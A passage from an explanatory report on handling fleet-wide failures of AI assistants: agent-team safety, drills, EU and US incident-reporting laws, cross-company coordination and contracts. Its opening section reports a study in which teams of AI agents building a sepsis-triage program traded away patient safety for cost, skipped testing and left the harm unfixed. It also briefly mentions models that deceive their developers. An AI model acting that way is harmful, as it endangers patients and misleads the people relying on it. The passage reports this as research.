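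In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found something similar in AI agents. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

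The teams usually gave up more than the single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent or from the team's results on a different task.

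In the sepsis task, the teams were less likely than the single agent to test the complete program, to notice that it harmed patients, and to fix the harm when they noticed it. Across the five models, the single agent's program caught an estimated 24 percentage points more cases than the team's. The gap fell to 4 points after the researchers allowed for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the problem and tried to fix it. This explanation was weaker for the news task, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

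Srinivasan and colleagues then tried different ways of organising the team. Requiring programmers to escalate safety concerns to the manager didn't close the gap in the sepsis task, and neither did making every programmer responsible for safety, probably because an agent can't escalate a fault it never looked for. The most reliable arrangement combined a written safety specification with a named safety lead, who was responsible for the complete program and could change any part of it. A safety lead without the specification also helped, but less consistently.

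All the agents were Claude models, and they were writing software rather than handling an incident, but the same gap could easily appear in an incident response. If ten agents each take four of the 40 tickets, each can finish its own four without anyone checking whether the whole fleet is safe. The company should make one named responder responsible for that check, with the authority to reopen any ticket and order new tests. A person is the better choice if all the agents run on the model that has just failed.

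### Exercises for the whole fleet

An exercise that covers only one node leaves most of this untested. A full exercise for the invented company would take away the help people usually rely on and measure how they manage without it.

| What the exercise tests | Condition | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve staff | An unannounced call at 02:00 | Reviewers at work within ten minutes |
| Separate tools | The usual login, chat and dashboards are off | Time until someone stops two test nodes |
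| AI responders | The agents are unavailable at first, then return with some wrong diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses that reviewers accept |
| Mutual aid | The partner company refuses because it is also in trouble | Time until the commander has another plan |
| Command | The usual commander doesn't answer | Time until someone else takes charge |
| Recovery | Simulated users all return at once | Whether the reopened nodes keep working |

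The evidence that exercises improve a real response is encouraging but limited. Facebook had long run "storm" drills, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. In 2021 these drills helped with the restart, which was risky because a sudden surge of traffic and electricity use could have caused new crashes, and services came back without another major failure. But no drill had simulated the loss of the whole network between data centres, and reaching the equipment was the slow part. This fits the idea that people get better at what they practise, although reaching locked buildings without a network would be hard for anyone.

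AIwire (2016) reported that Facebook's Jay Parikh had also found the tools built for the drills useful in everyday work. Facebook had major difficulty bringing a data centre back after a drill, so it could work on this problem long before a real outage.

When Front Door failed on 9 October, Microsoft staff took just over four hours to move the Azure Portal to another route. They took 1 hour and 41 minutes when it failed again on 29 October, according to the timeline from Mintlify (2025). Recent practice may explain the improvement, but the faults were different and Microsoft may also have changed its tools in between.

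Hospitals have studied disaster drills more systematically. In 2004, Edbert Hsu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of staff training for mass-casualty incidents. They found signs that drills can teach staff what to do, but judged the evidence limited and called for more rigorous evaluation. Better performance in a drill is also easier to measure than better survival in disasters, which are rare and differ from each other.

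The rarity of whole-fleet failures is a good reason to hold exercises despite the weak evidence. If β = 0.1, the invented fleet fails as a whole about 1.8 times a year, and each of the 25 reviewers is on duty for such a failure only about once in 2.3 years. Four exercises a year would give reviewers who attend them all about ten times as much experience. The company should change the fault each time, because a team that repeats the same one may only get better at that exercise.

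## Escalation between companies and to governments

The invented company can run exercises with its own staff, but the 40 nodes belong to 40 customers, each of whom knows things the company doesn't, and nobody sees all the harm. The pharmacy knows which patients got bad advice, but not that the hotel's assistant failed in the same minute. The company doesn't know what people did after reading the answers, although it knows which nodes received the update. If the company built its assistants on another developer's model, that developer may have heard similar complaints from other clients.

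### Eight authorities with one report each

Suppose the update goes out in late 2028, when the EU's main rules on high-risk AI will apply. Thirty customers are in the EU and ten are in the United States. High-risk systems are those the AI Act regulates most closely because they can endanger people's health, safety or rights. Suppose eight of the EU nodes are high-risk, though the hotel's booking assistant is not. Four ambulance services in four countries use the model to rank emergency calls, two banks in different countries use it to assess loans, an electricity company uses it to run its grid, and a manufacturer has built it into a medical device. Each of the eight fails badly enough to require a report.

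When a customer such as an ambulance service (the "deployer") identifies a serious incident, the EU AI Act requires it to inform the company (the "provider") immediately, and then its national authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the company doesn't answer within 24 hours, the ambulance service takes over the company's reporting duties.

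The company must then report to the authority in each country where an incident occurred, usually within 15 days. Each authority may therefore learn about the incident at its own ambulance service within a day, but wait two weeks to hear from the company, the only party that knows about the shared cause. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission, which may be the first public body to see all four ambulance cases.

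The other four incidents fall under other laws, because the AI Act requires reports only of fundamental rights breaches where another EU law already requires an equivalent report. The banks report to their financial supervisors under DORA. The electricity company reports to a national cybersecurity body under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, and the manufacturer reports to a medical-device regulator. All eight incidents have the same cause, but each is reported to a different authority. The other 32 failures may produce no official report.

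Who must report the ambulance incidents also depends on who built the systems.

| Who built the system | Who reports | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| The company, on its own general-purpose model | The company | The AI Office, a part of the Commission |
| The company, on another developer's model | The company | The authority of each country where an incident occurred |
| Each customer, on the company's model | Each ambulance service | Its own country's authority |

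The first row is new. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms. This would bring the four ambulance cases together at the AI Office. But the office has to forward the information only to the provider's country, which may not be any of the four where people were harmed.

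In the third row, the company may never see the ambulance services' reports, and the national authorities may not be ready for them. Forkast reported that only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities by June 2026.

### What the laws require

The table shows the position as of December 2026. Only the last row concerns how quickly a company must answer a call.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
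|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" | National authority or AI Office | Rules apply from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
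| EU AI Act and code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | The same harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach, if the model contributed | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a breach; 2 for infrastructure | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Duty since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, police or another safety agency | In force since 1 January 2026 |
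| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, defined much as in SB 53 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| California's AB 1777 | A first responder calls a driverless-car operator | 30 seconds | A person at the operator | Applies since 1 July 2026 |

The 2026 regulation did not change Article 73, the AI Act's reporting duty, which starts on 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until the later dates, so the duty probably covers nothing before then. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the rules will cover systems already on the market only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the 40 nodes were already running in November 2027, many of them could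 remain outside the rules for years.

The duty for general-purpose models is already in force, and the July amendment did not delay it, according to National Law Review. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers may follow the code or show compliance in another way. A developer that signs the code sends a first report without a root-cause analysis, updates it at least every four weeks, and files a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The developer can mark missing facts as missing, which helps when it knows that something is wrong but not why.

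In the United States, the 02:00 fault would probably not trigger any duty to report. SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Gomez and colleagues point out that a breach could affect 10,000 people and cause documented psychological harm without reaching either figure. The American customers have no duty to report under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because both laws apply to developers of the most capable models. The customers could still report the fault through the channels that both laws require for the public, which Sidley's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* and IRMI describe.

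New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident could fall later than California's 15-day deadline, because the two may run from different events. California's runs from discovery, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor counted the 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, in a memo reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). On that wording, a developer that took two weeks after discovery to decide could report on day 17 in New York, two days after California's deadline.

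AB 1777 followed years of complaints from cities about driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews. KQED quotes a San Francisco supervisor contrasting the law's 30-second limit for answering calls with the hold time of nearly an hour during the blackout. If six crews call within the same 30 seconds, the operator needs six people free to meet that limit. The law also lets emergency officials tell an operator to keep its fleet out of an area, which gives the operator two minutes to direct its cars. This suits a mass failure better because one message replaces many calls. At the hearing in March 2026, however, Waymo would not commit to connecting its software to the city's own "avoid the area" notices.

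### No joint report

None of these laws provides for several companies to file one report on a shared cause. The code of practice comes closest. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a developer may add similar incidents to its report on the first one if they occur within the reporting deadline. This helps a developer that knows about all the incidents, but not 40 customers who each know about one. According to IRMI, a RAISE report contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer's internal use of a model was involved. IRMI lists no field for other affected companies.

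The AI Act sets a two-day reporting deadline for a "widespread infringement", which includes a breach of EU law by one operator that harms people's collective interests in at least three member states at the same time. The draft guidance applies this deadline only if the event is also a serious incident. After two days, the company may not know whether ranking emergency calls wrongly in four countries broke such a law. The Act allows an incomplete first report, so the safest course is to send one within two days.

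Article 73 bars a provider from altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later study of the causes, unless it informs the authorities first. The draft guidance treats software updates, configuration changes and edited logs as possible alterations. At 02:00, the best test of a shared cause was to revert two nodes and see whether they recovered. That test probably counts as an investigation, though reverting the whole fleet to stop the harm arguably does not. Before running the test, the company can save an untouched copy of the faulty version and its logs, and send the authorities a two-line notice. It has eight authorities to notify, so it needs a list of addresses prepared in advance.

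### How other fields choose a coordinator

Security researchers often find a flaw in software that dozens of companies use. In multi-party vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the affected companies privately, and they all agree not to publish before a set date, an arrangement called an embargo. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, recommends in its guidelines choosing a coordinator early. The coordinator can be the finder, one of the companies, or a neutral body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The coordinator keeps the list of affected companies and shares findings before they are complete.

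It matters who is told about a problem early. In June 2017, Google researchers told chip makers about Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in most modern processors. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but the news came out six days early. Nobody had told the CERT Coordination Center beforehand. Its first public notice advised replacing the processors, but it soon changed that advice to installing software updates.

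An embargo suits an AI flaw that few people know about, such as a wording that defeats the safeguards of several vendors' models. It makes little sense for the 02:00 fault, because customers can already see it and need to know at once that other nodes are failing.

The EU's rules for reporting cyber incidents come closer to meeting that need. A company covered by NIS2 sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. The early warning has to state only whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. If an incident concerns two or more member states, the authorities in the country first notified tell the others and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

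In a large crisis, technical teams work through one network and senior officials through another, called EU-CyCLONe. The country holding the rotating presidency of the EU Council chairs EU-CyCLONe, and ENISA provides its staff. The chair is therefore already in place when a crisis starts, but it cannot give orders to national governments, so its role is closer to that of the wildfire agencies' coordination groups than to that of an incident commander.

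Public health has the clearest rule for reporting before the facts are certain. Under the International Health Regulations, every country keeps an office that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any hour. Some diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza, require notification after a single case. For other events, national officials ask four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
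2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If officials answer yes to two of the questions, their government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. If they know too little to answer, they can consult the WHO in confidence. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them. Its director-general, advised by an emergency committee, then decides whether the event is an international emergency.

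The invented company could give its customers a similar test. At 02:00, the pharmacist may not know why the assistant is refusing questions, but can say that the refusals could hurt someone and that the assistant has never behaved this way before. Answering yes to two of the test's questions is enough reason to call the company. The company can then act as coordinator, since only it has a list of all 40 customers.

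### Objections to early sharing

Companies may wait to report a failure because a customer doesn't want its competitors to hear about it, or because a developer doesn't want to reveal how to attack its model. The laws address some of these concerns. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. Companies can also share the technical signs of a fault without naming the customer. For example, a hotel can be told which update to suspect without learning that a pharmacy was affected.

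Liability is harder, because a report written on the first day may turn up in a lawsuit years later. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's position that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that nobody yet knows whether this will hold in practice. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) says that New York lets a company distinguish what it controlled from what third parties controlled. According to IRMI, private parties cannot sue under the state's RAISE Act, although injured people may have claims under other laws. The best protection is probably to keep the first report to facts, such as the time, the version and the number of affected nodes, and to label any suspected cause as unconfirmed.

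Rival developers may also worry that exchanging warnings could break competition law. In 2014, the US antitrust authorities addressed the same concern about cybersecurity and stated that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to break the law. A list of affected versions and error messages looks very similar to that kind of information, unlike prices, customer lists and release plans. An agreement between competitors to stop their services together would carry more legal risk than an exchange of warnings. Lawyers can approve a standard form for warnings in advance, so that engineers don't need legal advice during an incident.

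The draft guidance limits reporting to serious incidents because too many reports could swamp the authorities. A shared incident number would help more. If an official needs 30 minutes to read each of 40 separate reports, the reading takes 20 hours. Reading one common account for 30 minutes, plus a three-minute note from each customer, would take two and a half hours. Each customer would still describe its own harm, so an official could notice a case that doesn't fit the common account.

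Some early warnings will be wrong, but for the invented fleet they seem to take little time to check. If the company warns everyone after three reports in an hour, chance alone will cause about 0.8 false warnings a year. If each of the 40 customers spends ten minutes checking each one, that is about five hours of work a year in total. A customer with ten such suppliers would get eight false warnings a year, which is tolerable if each warning is short and a correction follows.

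A warning can do much more harm to whoever gives it. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus to the WHO on 24 November 2021, and other countries began banning flights from the region within two days. A supplier that reports early may similarly lose customers, while a competitor that keeps quiet does not. Legal duties to report reduce this disadvantage because they apply to both companies, but only for incidents above the legal threshold.

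Gomez and colleagues suggest three conditions for sending a warning before anyone has confirmed harm. There must be little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm must be likely without action, and no single party can be able to see both the danger and its results. The ambulance case meets all three conditions. The hotel case meets only the first and perhaps the third, so the company could tell the hotel without alerting a government.

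### What the contracts should settle

The law leaves most of the first hour to the company and its customers, so their contracts have to cover it.

| Subject | What to agree | At the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | A person and a substitute on each side, at every hour | The pharmacist on duty, then the manager |
| Severity terms | One scale for all 40 customers, with examples and a time limit for each level | Wrong advice about a dose counts as SEV-1 and requires a call within 15 minutes |
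| Logs | What each side records, how long it keeps it and who may read it | The company keeps versions and times; patients' names stay with the pharmacy |
| Halt rights | Who may stop a node, who must agree to restart it and who bears the cost | Either side may stop it; both must agree to restart |
| Lead reporter | Who writes the account of the shared cause | The company writes it; the pharmacy adds the harm to its patients |

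Someone outside the company, such as a law firm or an insurer, should hold the full list of customers. Otherwise, if the company is unreachable, the pharmacy has no way to find the other 39 customers.

The legal limit of 24 hours is far too long for the first call. If a fleet-wide fault costs $2 million an hour, as in the earlier example, and every customer waits a full day to report it, losses will reach $48 million before the company hears of it. The severity terms have to be the same for everyone, because a company that has negotiated 40 definitions of "critical" will have to translate between them during the incident.

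Companies need to agree on privacy rules for logs as well as on what the logs contain, or privacy controls may delay the investigation, as they did at Anthropic in 2025. The pharmacy could agree to release a conversation after removing the patient's name, and specify who may approve this at night. Signatories to the EU's code must keep their incident records for at least five years, so a contract that lets a customer delete its logs after 30 days could leave the company unable to complete its final report.

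Penalties for downtime can undermine the right to halt. If the contracts double the hourly cost of a halt, the company's threshold for halting rises from 5% to 10%, although the danger to users hasn't changed. The contracts should therefore waive penalties for good-faith safety stops. Customers will reasonably want to check that the company doesn't describe ordinary outages as safety stops, so the waiver could require a written reason within a day.

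The lead reporter writes the technical account, assigns the incident number and sends both to all 40 customers. A contract can't transfer a customer's legal duty to report, so the ambulance services and the banks still have to file their own reports on time, attaching the company's account if it has arrived. The contract should also name a second lead in case the company is too busy or has an interest in delay. For the ambulance services, the second lead could be the largest of the four, which would collect the others' cases and send them to the Commission under one number.
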